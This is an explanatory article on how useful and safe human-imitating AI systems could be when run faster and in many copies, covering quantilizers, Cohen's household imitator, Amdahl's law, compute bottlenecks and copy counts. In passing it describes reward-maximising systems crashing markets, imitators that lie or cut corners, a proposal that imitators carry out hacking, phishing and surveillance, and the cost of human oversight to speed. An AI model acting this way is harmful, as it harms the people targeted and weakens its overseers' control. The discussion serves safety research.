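# Speed, copies and scale: how useful could an AI be that only does what a skilled human would?

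## What is a human-imitating AI, and why run it fast and in many copies?

A human-imitating AI, or imitator, is a system that developers train to act as a particular human, or a typical skilled human, would act in the same situation. The idea belongs to AI safety, the field that studies how to build powerful AI systems without causing disasters. A machine that behaves like an ordinary competent person seems less alarming than one that pursues a goal by whatever means work best, but it also seems less useful. A perfect imitation of an accountant does only what human accountants can already do. Some researchers answer that software can run much faster than a brain, and in as many copies as the available computers can hold, so a large, fast workforce of imitators might finish work that living people could never finish in time.

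### Imitating a person and maximising a score

Imitation learning starts from a record of an expert's behaviour in many situations. Each entry pairs a situation, s, with the action, a, that the expert took, with no score for how good the action was. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which the survey *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) covers. It adjusts the system's action probabilities, π(a|s), to minimise the average of −log π(a|s) over the record. For each entry, −log π(a|s) is near zero when the system gives the expert's action a probability close to one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

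Suppose a doctor who sees certain symptoms orders a blood test seven times in ten and sends the patient home the other three. With enough data, the trained system orders the test with probability 0.7 and sends the patient home with probability 0.3. It does not always pick the more common choice or work out which choice is better for the patient. The base distribution is the set of probabilities with which the imitated human would take each possible action.

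In reinforcement learning, by contrast, developers supply a reward, a number that rates results, and training strengthens whatever behaviour produces more of it. A reward usually leaves out things people care about. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a system that is meant to win money on the stock market and whose objective ignores whether the market crashes. If causing a crash is the most profitable option available, a capable enough system will cause one. A human trader almost never would, partly out of decency, partly for fear of prison, and partly because the plan would not occur to them. An AI that imitates the trader picks up the effect of all these restraints without anyone having to list them.

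In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) apply the same idea to the worst case, human extinction. They note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they had such control. A system that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, easy to tell from the real thing. Training an imitator means removing such differences, so more powerful training should make this outcome less likely, whereas a more powerful search for a flawed reward makes it more likely. Their conclusion covers only extinction, and imitators may still lie and cut corners, as people do. Critics also doubt that a learned imitation would stay faithful in conditions its training never covered.

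Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the quantilizer, a design partway between imitating and maximising, which picks at random from the top fraction q of actions drawn from the base distribution. For example, a bank's system might draw 1,000 trading plans from a model of human traders, rank them by expected profit and carry out one of the best 100 at random, so that q is 0.1. If exactly one of the 1,000 plans would crash the market and that plan ranks first, a maximiser choosing among them picks it every time, a pure imitator one time in 1,000, and the quantilizer one time in 100. This is a tenfold increase over the imitator, the most that a q of 0.1 can produce, but the quantilizer's ordinary choices are much more profitable than an average trader's. MIRI describes the quantilizer as a compromise, potentially "more useful than a digitized human".

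### The ceiling on usefulness

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post on building a quantilizer from a language model, starts with a system that draws a single action and carries it out. Such a system is no more powerful than a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both have low probability under the base distribution. Its operators can make it more powerful by asking for an unusually capable person, or by drawing many actions and keeping the best. Both methods work by moving it towards behaviour that is rarer among humans and that people therefore have little reason to trust.

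Other papers describe the same limit. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), there is no reason to expect pure imitation learning to produce abilities beyond those of the people imitated. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda based on learned rewards, notes, however, that when imitation has outperformed humans, it has typically done so by carrying out human action sequences faster and with fewer lapses. It still rates imitation as unlikely to compete with other methods in the longer term, but leaves open the possibility of using imitators as research assistants that help make other AI systems safe.

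The case for running the system faster and in more copies starts from that exception. Both increase how many actions fit into a day while leaving each action as ordinary as before, whereas selecting more strongly among human actions changes which actions the system takes.

### Cohen's proposal

The AI safety researcher Michael Cohen made this case briefly in a 2019 forum post, *Just Imitate Humans?*. He worried that some laboratory would build an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broad abilities at or above the human level) that was hostile to human interests. He asked whether computer imitations of humans could prevent that, either by forming a single dominant power or through worldwide coordination and preventive policing. His reasons for optimism were that the imitations could run much faster than a human thinks and that people could make very many of them, though he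 didn't estimate how fast or how many.

To gather the data, Cohen would put a group of people in a house with a computer that shows them material such as images, videos and audio files, and they would respond at the keyboard. Each keyboard entry counts as an action, and everything that appears between two entries counts as an observation. Cohen notes that the people can be happy and can earnestly try to follow instructions. A learning algorithm then looks for the policy that is most probable given the record. A policy is a rule that turns a history of observations into probabilities for the next action. When the operators are satisfied, they freeze the policy. The computer then runs only that policy and no longer has to compare many hypotheses, so Cohen expected the frozen imitator to be fast. He assumed unlimited computing power for the learning stage and granted that a real system would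 need approximations.

In the discussion under the post, Cohen described how these imitators would work. Members of the household take turns at the keyboard, so the AI always imitates someone who is rested. Its jobs might include monitoring computers and individuals, writing code, earning money, managing other imitators, hacking, and phishing. "Safe" in this debate means only that the AI is unlikely to end humanity. Cohen wanted to organize the imitators in a flexible management hierarchy, where managers could shift resources between copies and change who reports to whom. He thought this might work better than the fixed tree of HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an imagined scheme in which a human answers a question with the help of imitations that can consult further imitations.

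He also described a version that hands a decision to the real people in the household whenever it expects to learn more than a set amount from seeing what a human would do next. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) later worked out a formal scheme like this. Its imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of every available action, and the remainder is the probability that it consults the human. If it gives 0.6 to one reply and 0.3 to another, it consults the human with probability 0.1. The paper proved that these requests quickly become rare.

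A commenter pointed out that an imitator running far faster than its household also takes in far more than the household can read, so a person who steps in has not seen most of what came before. In response, Cohen withdrew his suggestion that imitators could learn new skills from a textbook, but maintained that they could do the other jobs competently even if the humans had time to review only the last hundred or so exchanges. This is a large concession for a scheme that relies on speed, because much of what a person gains from extra years of work is accumulated learning.

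In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth defends a variant that imitates one person rather than a household and does research rather than policing. He compares it to a brain scan that runs as software. If a learning algorithm could produce an equally faithful imitation from a person's behaviour and neural data, safety researchers could run themselves faster and work at, say, 100 times the present rate. In a shorter post, *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, he calls the result an "effectively superhuman alignment researcher" (alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want). Wyeth expects pure imitation to use computing power much less efficiently than reinforcement learning on top of a huge model, so his plan works best if the world pauses the more dangerous kinds of AI.

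### The argument as premises

Two terms help to state the argument that Cohen and Wyeth share. The speed-up factor is the number of hours of human-equivalent thinking an imitator does in one hour of clock time. A copy is one running instance of the imitator, with its own task and memory. The argument needs five premises.

1. Skilled humans could reach the goal if they had enough time and enough hands. *False if the goal depends on an idea that no human would reach, however long they worked.*
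2. Imitators supply the time and the hands. *False if accurate imitators turn out to be slow, or too expensive to run in bulk.*
3. The work of many imitators can be combined. *False if coordination uses up what each new copy adds, or if every step has to wait for the one before.*
4. Combining the work keeps the safety of imitation. *False if a fast crowd of imitators does serious harm that the humans they copy would not do.*
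5. The result arrives soon enough to matter. *False if somebody else builds a dangerous system first.*

The conclusion that imitators could reach the goal safely and in time requires all five. How hard each one is to satisfy depends on the goal. For policing, the first and third look fairly easy, because human institutions already inspect and monitor, and they divide the work by place and by suspect. Timing is harder, since a police force fails if it arrives after the crime. Cohen added that someone would have to convince every serious AGI laboratory to stick to imitating humans, a challenge he called "neither trivial nor hopeless".

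For research, the first premise is less certain, because nobody knows whether humans could solve alignment with any amount of time. Combining the half-formed ideas of a thousand thinkers is also harder than combining the reports of a thousand inspectors. Wyeth's version avoids some of this difficulty by relying on the speed of a single imitation, which needs less coordination, but the imitation must then stay faithful over the equivalent of a very long career.

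### Which kinds of superintelligence the argument uses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, distinguished three ways a system could surpass human intelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and people can improve it by adding members or organising them better. Under the definition in the EA Forum's *collective superintelligence* entry, the whole must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains, so a somewhat larger company would not qualify. A quality superintelligence does intellectual tasks that humans cannot manage in practice, just as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

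Human-imitating AIs offer speed and numbers, but not a better quality of thought. A 1998 *FAQ* on superintelligence, discussed on the Extropians transhumanist mailing list, notes that a human mind running a thousand times faster could think a thousand times more thoughts in the same time, but that no amount of speeding up a dog's brain would make it equivalent to a human one. The question behind the first premise is whether some problems are beyond humans in the way algebra is beyond dogs.

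Bostrom held that each form could eventually produce the others. For instance, a fast enough society of human-like minds might design a mind of higher quality. This does little to help the imitation proposal, because the new mind would not imitate anybody, and the argument that it behaves like a human would no longer apply.

Running an imitator faster is also different from running more copies of it. The reading guide gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel find it only slightly sooner than one person would. A group has to divide the task and spend time communicating, and none of its members works any faster. The guide concludes that a speed intelligence can do anything a comparable collective can, except perhaps where a group benefits from its members' different knowledge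 and approaches. Copies of one imitator would lack this diversity, at least at first. Cohen's scheme allows for it, since he would record many households and put a label before each observation to select which household the system imitates.

### Why today's AI agents are only partial evidence

No laboratory has built Cohen's household imitator. The closest existing systems are the language models behind today's AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. These models begin as imitators in a broad sense, because in the first phase of training, called pre-training, they learn to predict the next piece of an enormous body of mostly human text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model learns in this phase to simulate many different characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. According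 to Anthropic's short account of the same theory, *persona selection model*, human-like behaviour appears to be the default for such models. However, a pre-trained model imitates everyone who wrote the text, including incompetent and malicious people, while Cohen wanted to copy a few well-disposed people he had chosen.

Reinforcement learning then takes the agents further from pure imitation. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recounts that developers relied mainly on pre-training from 2018 to 2023, then shifted towards adding large amounts of reinforcement learning. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe all leading language models as reinforcement learners held near a purely predictive base policy. The agent can improve its score, but it incurs a penalty that grows as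 its action probabilities move away from the base policy's. The penalty has a similar purpose to a quantilizer, but the paper shows that it can fail to restrain the agent.

Experiments with these agents therefore test some premises more directly than others. When a hundred copies of a model write a program together, experimenters can measure how fast the copies work and how much effort they spend avoiding clashes and merging results. A team of pure imitators would have to do the same kinds of coordination work. The quality of the finished program is weaker evidence, because reinforcement learning may have given each agent skills that imitation alone would not. A harmful shortcut by such an agent is not clear evidence against imitation either, because training for reward may have caused it. The coordination measurements may also differ from those for a faithful imitator, which would copy people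 with years of practice at working together and might coordinate better than an agent trained mostly on solitary tasks.

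## How much does speed alone add?

Suppose developers build a single AI that faithfully imitates a good engineer, then change only its speed. It has no colleagues and starts out knowing only what the engineer knows. How much more it gets done than the engineer depends on how fast it runs, what that speed costs, and how much of the job is thinking.

### Speed-up factors in working time

A full-time human job takes about 2,000 hours a year. An imitator needs no nights or weekends off, since Cohen's version always imitates a rested member of the household. Even at a speed-up factor of 1, it works 8,760 hours a year, which is more than four human working years.

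| Speed-up factor | Time to do one working year (2,000 hours) | Time to do a 40-year career (80,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 days | 9 years |
| 10 | 8 days | 11 months |
| 100 | 20 hours | 33 days |
| 10,000 | 12 minutes | 8 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 7 seconds | 5 minutes |

The two largest speedups come from a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a particular brain. At 10,000 times human speed, it would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom seems to be counting calendar years, since eight hours times a million is about 900 years without a break, or 4,000 years of forty-hour weeks. All these conversions assume that the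 imitation keeps behaving like the original over such a long run.

To a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human's, the outside world would seem almost to stand still. Bostrom imagines that when a friend drops a teacup, such a mind could order a replacement and then read a couple of papers while the cup is still falling. A bacterial culture that takes twelve hours to grow would seem to it to take almost fourteen years. *Superintelligence 5* mentions two partial remedies, a very small body or a virtual environment, but neither would make the bacteria grow faster.

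### How fast the models of 2026 run

Language models produce text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page of measurements from an independent testing firm, gives 62 tokens per second for a model that the AI company Anthropic released in September 2026. That is about 2,800 words a minute, roughly nineteen times as fast as people speak. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives a roughly similar speed for a model that OpenAI released the same month.

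Special hardware makes models faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol can run at up to 750 tokens per second on chips made by Cerebras, fourteen times the standard speed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) reports that a smaller coding model exceeds 1,000 tokens per second. A rate of 1,000 tokens per second is about 300 times the speed of speech, but Bostrom's 10,000-fold emulation would talk more than thirty times faster than that.

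Speech is a poor measure of thinking, however. People put only some of their thoughts into words, while models often write pages of trial reasoning before they answer. In Artificial Analysis' *Anthropic*, a comparison of that company's models, Claude Fable 5.2 takes 5.5 minutes per test task at its lowest effort setting and 42 minutes at its highest, and its score on the firm's combined index rises from 54 to 65. A true speed-up factor would compare how long the model and the person take to do the same job equally well. It could be far below 19 if the model needs many false starts, or far above 19 if the person would have to look everything up.

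Faster service costs more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a standard price of $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. According to Anthropic's documentation, fast mode runs the same model up to 2.5 times faster for double the price, $16 and $80. When fast mode first appeared in February, for the older Claude Opus 4.6, it cost six times the normal price, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these releases on his blog. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and tight deadlines, and the standard mode for long autonomous tasks, which are the closest thing on its list to what a research imitator would do.

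The premium exists partly because of how the chips work. To produce each token, a chip has to read from its memory the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. One reading can serve many conversations at once, so operators group conversations into batches. A larger batch produces more text in total, but each conversation advances more slowly. Faster service therefore needs smaller batches, which leave fewer customers to share the cost of each reading.

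Operators therefore have to choose between fewer fast copies and more slow ones. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and the forecaster Eli Lifland imagine a future company and assume that one AI researcher at fifty times human speed needs about ten H100s (a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022), while one at human speed needs a fifth of an H100. Ten chips could then run either one fast researcher or fifty slow ones, with the same total amount of thinking. This leaves out the savings from larger batches, so the real number of slow researchers would be higher. The slow copies are the better choice if a job splits cleanly into parts. Speed is worth having fewer copies when each step has to wait for the one before, which is why it matters so much to the objection that deep insight comes in a sequence.

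### The share that does not speed up

Almost no project consists only of thinking. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as far as that part fills the running time, and the same arithmetic applies to projects. Let p be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and s the speed-up factor. The thinking now takes p/s of the original time and everything else still takes 1 − p, so the project as a whole runs faster by

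1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a new battery takes five years to develop. Engineers spend 48 months reading, designing and analysing, and 12 months waiting for test cells to charge and discharge, so p is 0.8. An imitator that thinks 100 times faster cuts the 48 months to about two weeks. The 12 months of testing remain, so the project takes 12.5 months, which is 4.8 times faster. Infinitely fast thinking would make it 5 times faster. A tenfold speed-up already gives most of that benefit, making the project 3.6 times faster, and even the 2.5-fold speed-up that Anthropic sells would make it 1.9 times faster.

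The ceiling is 1/(1 − p), so it rises steeply as the share of time spent waiting approaches zero. A mathematician who spends 99% of the time thinking would work about 50 times faster if thinking sped up a hundredfold. Wyeth hopes that imitated safety researchers could work at 100 times the present rate, but if even 1% of their time now goes on waiting, thinking 100 times faster would get them only about half of that.

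The slow share consists of different things in different fields. Biologists wait for cells to divide, and a clinical trial has to run long enough to show whether patients recover. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, makes the related point that much research may need equipment and laboratories as well as researchers. Software projects wait for computers to finish training runs and tests. Nearly every project waits for people, such as a customer choosing between two designs or a regulator approving one.

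Human oversight also belongs to the slow share, which is awkward for a proposal about safety because checking the imitator's work reduces its speed advantage. An imitator at 100 times human speed does an eight-hour day's work in just under five minutes. If a supervisor then spends five minutes reading the result before the imitator may continue, the effective speed-up falls from 100 to 49. Five minutes is very little time to check a day's work, but an hour-long review would cut the speed-up to about 7.

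Waiting delays a project, but the imitator can use the time for other work. Cohen wanted imitators to monitor computers and individuals. A suspect types at human speed, so an imitator running at 100 times that speed could watch about a hundred suspects by switching between them. Likewise, a fast battery engineer could start other projects while the cells charge. Speed is then much like having extra copies, except that one mind keeps track of all the projects.

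### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a broader version of this objection in his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, named after his term for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was answering predictions that superhuman AI would defeat ageing and death soon after it arrived. Kelly argued that nobody can work out how cells age just by thinking about existing data, and that researchers need new experiments, which run at the pace of cells and bodies. He expected simulation to help only somewhat, because simulations run faster than the things they model by leaving something out.

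Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts much of this in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He names five things that limit what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, constraints that come from people (such as laws and habits), and the laws of physics. He expects these limits to hold AI back badly at first, and expects AI to get around many of them later, for instance with laboratory methods that replace slow animal trials. He forecasts that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10, roughly a tenfold acceleration. That is modest given that he assumes millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners and run at 10 to 100 times human speed. By Amdahl's law, even a tenfold gain is possible only if at most a tenth of the original time is spent on work that can't be sped up.

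Amodei's reply is that the slow share can shrink. A scientist with months to plan between experiments can drop uninformative tests, combine others, and try the rest in simulation first. If the battery imitator avoids half of its tests this way, the waiting falls from 12 months to 6 and the overall gain nearly doubles, from 4.8 to 9.3. Infinite speed without better planning would have raised the gain only to 5. So once thinking is fast, most of the further gain comes from needing fewer experiments.

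How many experiments planning can save depends on the subject being studied. Electronic engineers test most of a chip's design in simulators that have proved accurate for earlier generations of chips. No simulator of human ageing is nearly as accurate, and building one would take many of the slow experiments it was meant to replace. An imitator is also limited to planning as well as a skilled human with plenty of time would, and a person who has thought about the next experiment for a year will probably not choose much better after ten years.

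### Does computing power cap AI research?

AI research seems well suited to speeding up, because its experiments are computations and don't require waiting for cells or patients. But the experiments need a great many chips, and speeding up researchers doesn't supply more chips. If a company's computing power, or compute, stays fixed, it is unclear how much more progress extra research labour would bring.

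Participants in this debate often borrow a formula from economics, the constant elasticity of substitution function. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson writes the pace of progress, Y, as

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where K is compute, L is research labour, and α, which he sets at 0.5, is the weight on compute. Today's values of K and L both count as 1. The number ρ measures how well one input can stand in for the other. At ρ = −1 and with K fixed, the formula is exactly Amdahl's law, and half of the work cannot speed up at all. As ρ rises towards zero, extra thinking makes up for more of the missing compute, for example by finding experiments that need fewer chips. Every negative ρ still sets a ceiling on progress, however much labour the company adds. The ceiling is 2 times the present pace at ρ = −1, about 6 at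 −0.4, 32 at −0.2 and 1,024 at −0.1. At zero it disappears.

The answer therefore depends on ρ. In a post that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research, so it used a figure from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch inferred that any runaway progress from better software alone would end before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson notes that economists' estimates for other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

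Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher ρ in AI research. The economists' studies measure what happens when firms hire more workers, not when workers think faster or better. The ratio of labour to capital in those studies changes by about a factor of two, whereas this debate concerns factors of thousands. Over longer periods the estimates tend to move towards zero, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever is plentiful, and fast thinkers could reorganise in days. He also finds the low ceilings hard to believe. He thinks that if trillions of brilliant researchers joined the field tomorrow, they would surely make it more than ten times faster by running smaller experiments, stopping hopeless ones early and improving every layer of the software.

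His best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%, where an explosion means that AI systems improving AI software achieve the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year, with no new hardware. In a separate paper, Davidson and Houlden use a milder standard. They give about 60% odds that such a process compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it compresses more than ten years into that time.

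These odds are for systems that keep getting smarter, which pure imitators do not. The effect of a fixed increase in labour matters more for imitators, and the two sides disagree less about it. With a hundredfold increase, Davidson's formula gives progress that is 3.9 times faster if ρ is −0.4, the value Epoch borrowed, 6 times faster if ρ is −0.2, and 10 times faster if ρ is zero. The choice of ρ makes the difference between a modest gain and an enormous one only when the increase in labour is much larger.

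Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the relationship using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in all. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If the two inputs can easily replace each other, companies should respond by using far more compute per employee. They express the strength of this response as an elasticity, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). There is a ceiling on how far labour can stand in for compute if σ is below 1, but not if it is above 1.

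Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which is strong evidence against the bottleneck. Their second model gave −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments rises with them. The models use different inputs. The first uses raw compute, which became cheaper. The second uses experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, which became more expensive as those runs grew.

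Neither figure is well supported. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, so they cannot test whether progress slows when that number falls. Davidson argues that the number did fall over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, and that progress did not slow. The first model's estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute. Another method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, across the threshold that determines whether a ceiling exists.

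A forum post, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, proposes settling such questions with experiments, including one that gives research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. In the meantime it takes an intermediate position, with no hard ceiling but about two thirds of the weight on compute. Under that assumption, a hundredfold increase in labour would make progress about 4.6 times faster.

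### The slow corporation

Greenblatt and Lifland ask instead how much a company would lose if its staff became slower. They compare three imaginary companies, each with the same total amount of compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at today's median | Mixed, some of them excellent | All at the level of the world's best 100 |
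| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp is a large AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research. Its staff work fifty times faster, so a year feels like fifty years to them and the chips seem fifty times slower. This is why the table gives them so much time and so little hardware. SlowCorp has the reverse problem, with more chips than it could use well and only a week to decide what to do with them.

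Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If slowing the staff down reduces progress that much, they argue, speeding them up should increase it by a similar factor, so AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp. Their best guess is about twenty times faster. A reader who expects automation to help only a little has to explain why SlowCorp would not fall far behind NormalCorp, or why extra speed stops mattering at the present speed of human thought. They also imagine aliens who think fifty times more slowly than people do, and who could doubt the value of human speed on the same grounds.

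Their comparison with farming shows how the symmetry could fail. A farmer who loses 99% of the water loses most of the wheat, but a hundred times more water hardly improves the harvest, because the farmer then runs short of land. Davidson's formula behaves the same way. At ρ = −0.2 and equal weights, a fiftyfold slowdown cuts progress by a factor of 10, close to what Greenblatt and Lifland guess for SlowCorp, while a fiftyfold speed-up makes progress only 4.9 times faster. The two effects are equal only at ρ = 0, where each is a factor of about 7.

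Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that AI companies are in the farmer's position. The compute available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and the field has kept advancing, so they see no sign of a narrow balance between compute and labour that extra labour would upset. A commenter on the post objected that the number of experiments near the largest scale did not grow in that period, and asked whether researchers could have developed reasoning models by experimenting only on systems as small as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One reply was that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models. It might use about a thousandth of the training compute, a loss that a little over four years of progress in algorithms at today's rate would make up for.

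The twentyfold guess reflects gains in the quality and number of staff as well as speed. AutomatedCorp's fiftyfold speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock, plus some benefit from better coordination, so each researcher thinks at most about 17 times faster than a human. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Forethought cites, the median guess was that raising every employee to the level of the best one would by itself make progress six times faster. Greenblatt and Lifland count the fiftyfold increase in staff as only about a threefold increase in useful labour, because they expect each extra researcher in so large a company to add very little.

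## What do many independent copies add?

The chips that run one engineer very fast could instead run thousands or millions of copies at ordinary speed. If the copies cannot send each other messages, they spend no effort coordinating, but they also cannot build on what the others have found.

### How many copies could run?

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, gave an early estimate in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog. Developers need far more computation to train a large model than to run it, so whoever trains the first human-level system already has the chips to run a great many copies. Karnofsky took his figures from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose framework suggested about 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 operations per second for running. One copy would use about 3.15 × 10^21 operations in a year, so the training computers could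 run

10^30 / (3.15 × 10^21) ≈ 320 million copies

for a year. Both inputs were guesses about a system that Karnofsky imagined for around 2036.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, starts from a real company instead. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day, at roughly 4,000 tokens each, and other uses added perhaps a quarter, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's chips gave 10 to 100 trillion. Epoch AI used a median of 19 trillion and divided it by the number of tokens in a human working day. The result depends heavily on how one measures a working day in tokens.

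| Measure of a human working day | Amount | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| What GPT-5 needs to do eight hours of human software work | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| The brain's computation, at 10^15 operations per second | about 10^20 operations | about 100,000 |

Epoch AI combined the first two measures into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. A worker here means one person's daily output, so 70,000 copies that each did a hundred days' work per day would also count as 7 million workers. The figure covers only tasks that the model could already do.

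Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a newer estimate, from October 2026, of how many agents could run at once. The AI chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could have enough memory for 33 to 171 million agents on the best models, or billions on efficient open ones. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a single leading company will run about a million copies at fifty times human thinking speed at the end of 2027, using 6% of its compute.

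None of these figures is for a human-imitating AI, which might need more hardware to match a particular person closely. But even if it needed a hundred times as much memory as today's agents, the low end of Epoch AI's range would still allow 330,000 copies. By comparison, all the frontier AI companies together employ roughly 10,000 people.

### Many tasks, one copy each

When copies work on unrelated tasks, twice as many copies do about twice as much work. The benefit is slightly less than double because sensible operators start with the most valuable tasks, and because copies may have to wait for the same database or laboratory.

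OpenAI tried this on mathematics, and on October 6, 2026, it published 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on about 9.3% of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share of the 372 that were fully solved at 63%, and the share solved only in special cases at 27%. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

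OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this costs $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result.

This calculation is possible only because OpenAI disclosed how many problems it tried. In August it had published ten results that cost under $2,000 each, but Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without solving them.

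OpenAI had earlier spent millions of dollars on one famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A company can therefore spend a similar sum on one very hard result or on hundreds of easier ones. The most celebrated paper of the October release also needed more than the usual procedure. It proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8.

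Searches through data are just as easy to divide among copies. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they worked about 20,000 hours in total, or ten human working years. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) describes a survey of 1.9 billion protein clusters for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents collected 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). The top candidates included a family of enzymes whose genes sit beside a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long.

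Ordinary search software looks for features that researchers specify in advance, so it misses oddities like this. A human expert might notice the repeats, but no expert can read billions of sequences. Bulk reading like this is close to what the imitation argument predicts, because a skilled person could do each step.

Biologists dispute how much credit the agents deserve. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the find, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report, cites one biologist's objection that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part and the real discovery is working out what it does. As of early October, nobody had worked out what the new system does.

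Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had already found the pattern and had shared its unpublished work with Claude. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) quotes him calling the two results "essentially the same finding". He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot see them (*Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The Irish Times, 2026). If Mestre is right about the guidance, the search still shows that copies can read large amounts of material, but it is weaker evidence that they can decide where to look.

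### One task, many attempts

Operators can also give every copy the same task and keep the best result. Imagine ranking everything the imitator might produce on that task from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single attempt is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, so its average rank is 1/2. The chance that all N independent attempts fall below a rank u is u^N. Averaging over all values of u gives the expected rank of the best attempt:

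1 − 1/(N + 1) = N/(N + 1).

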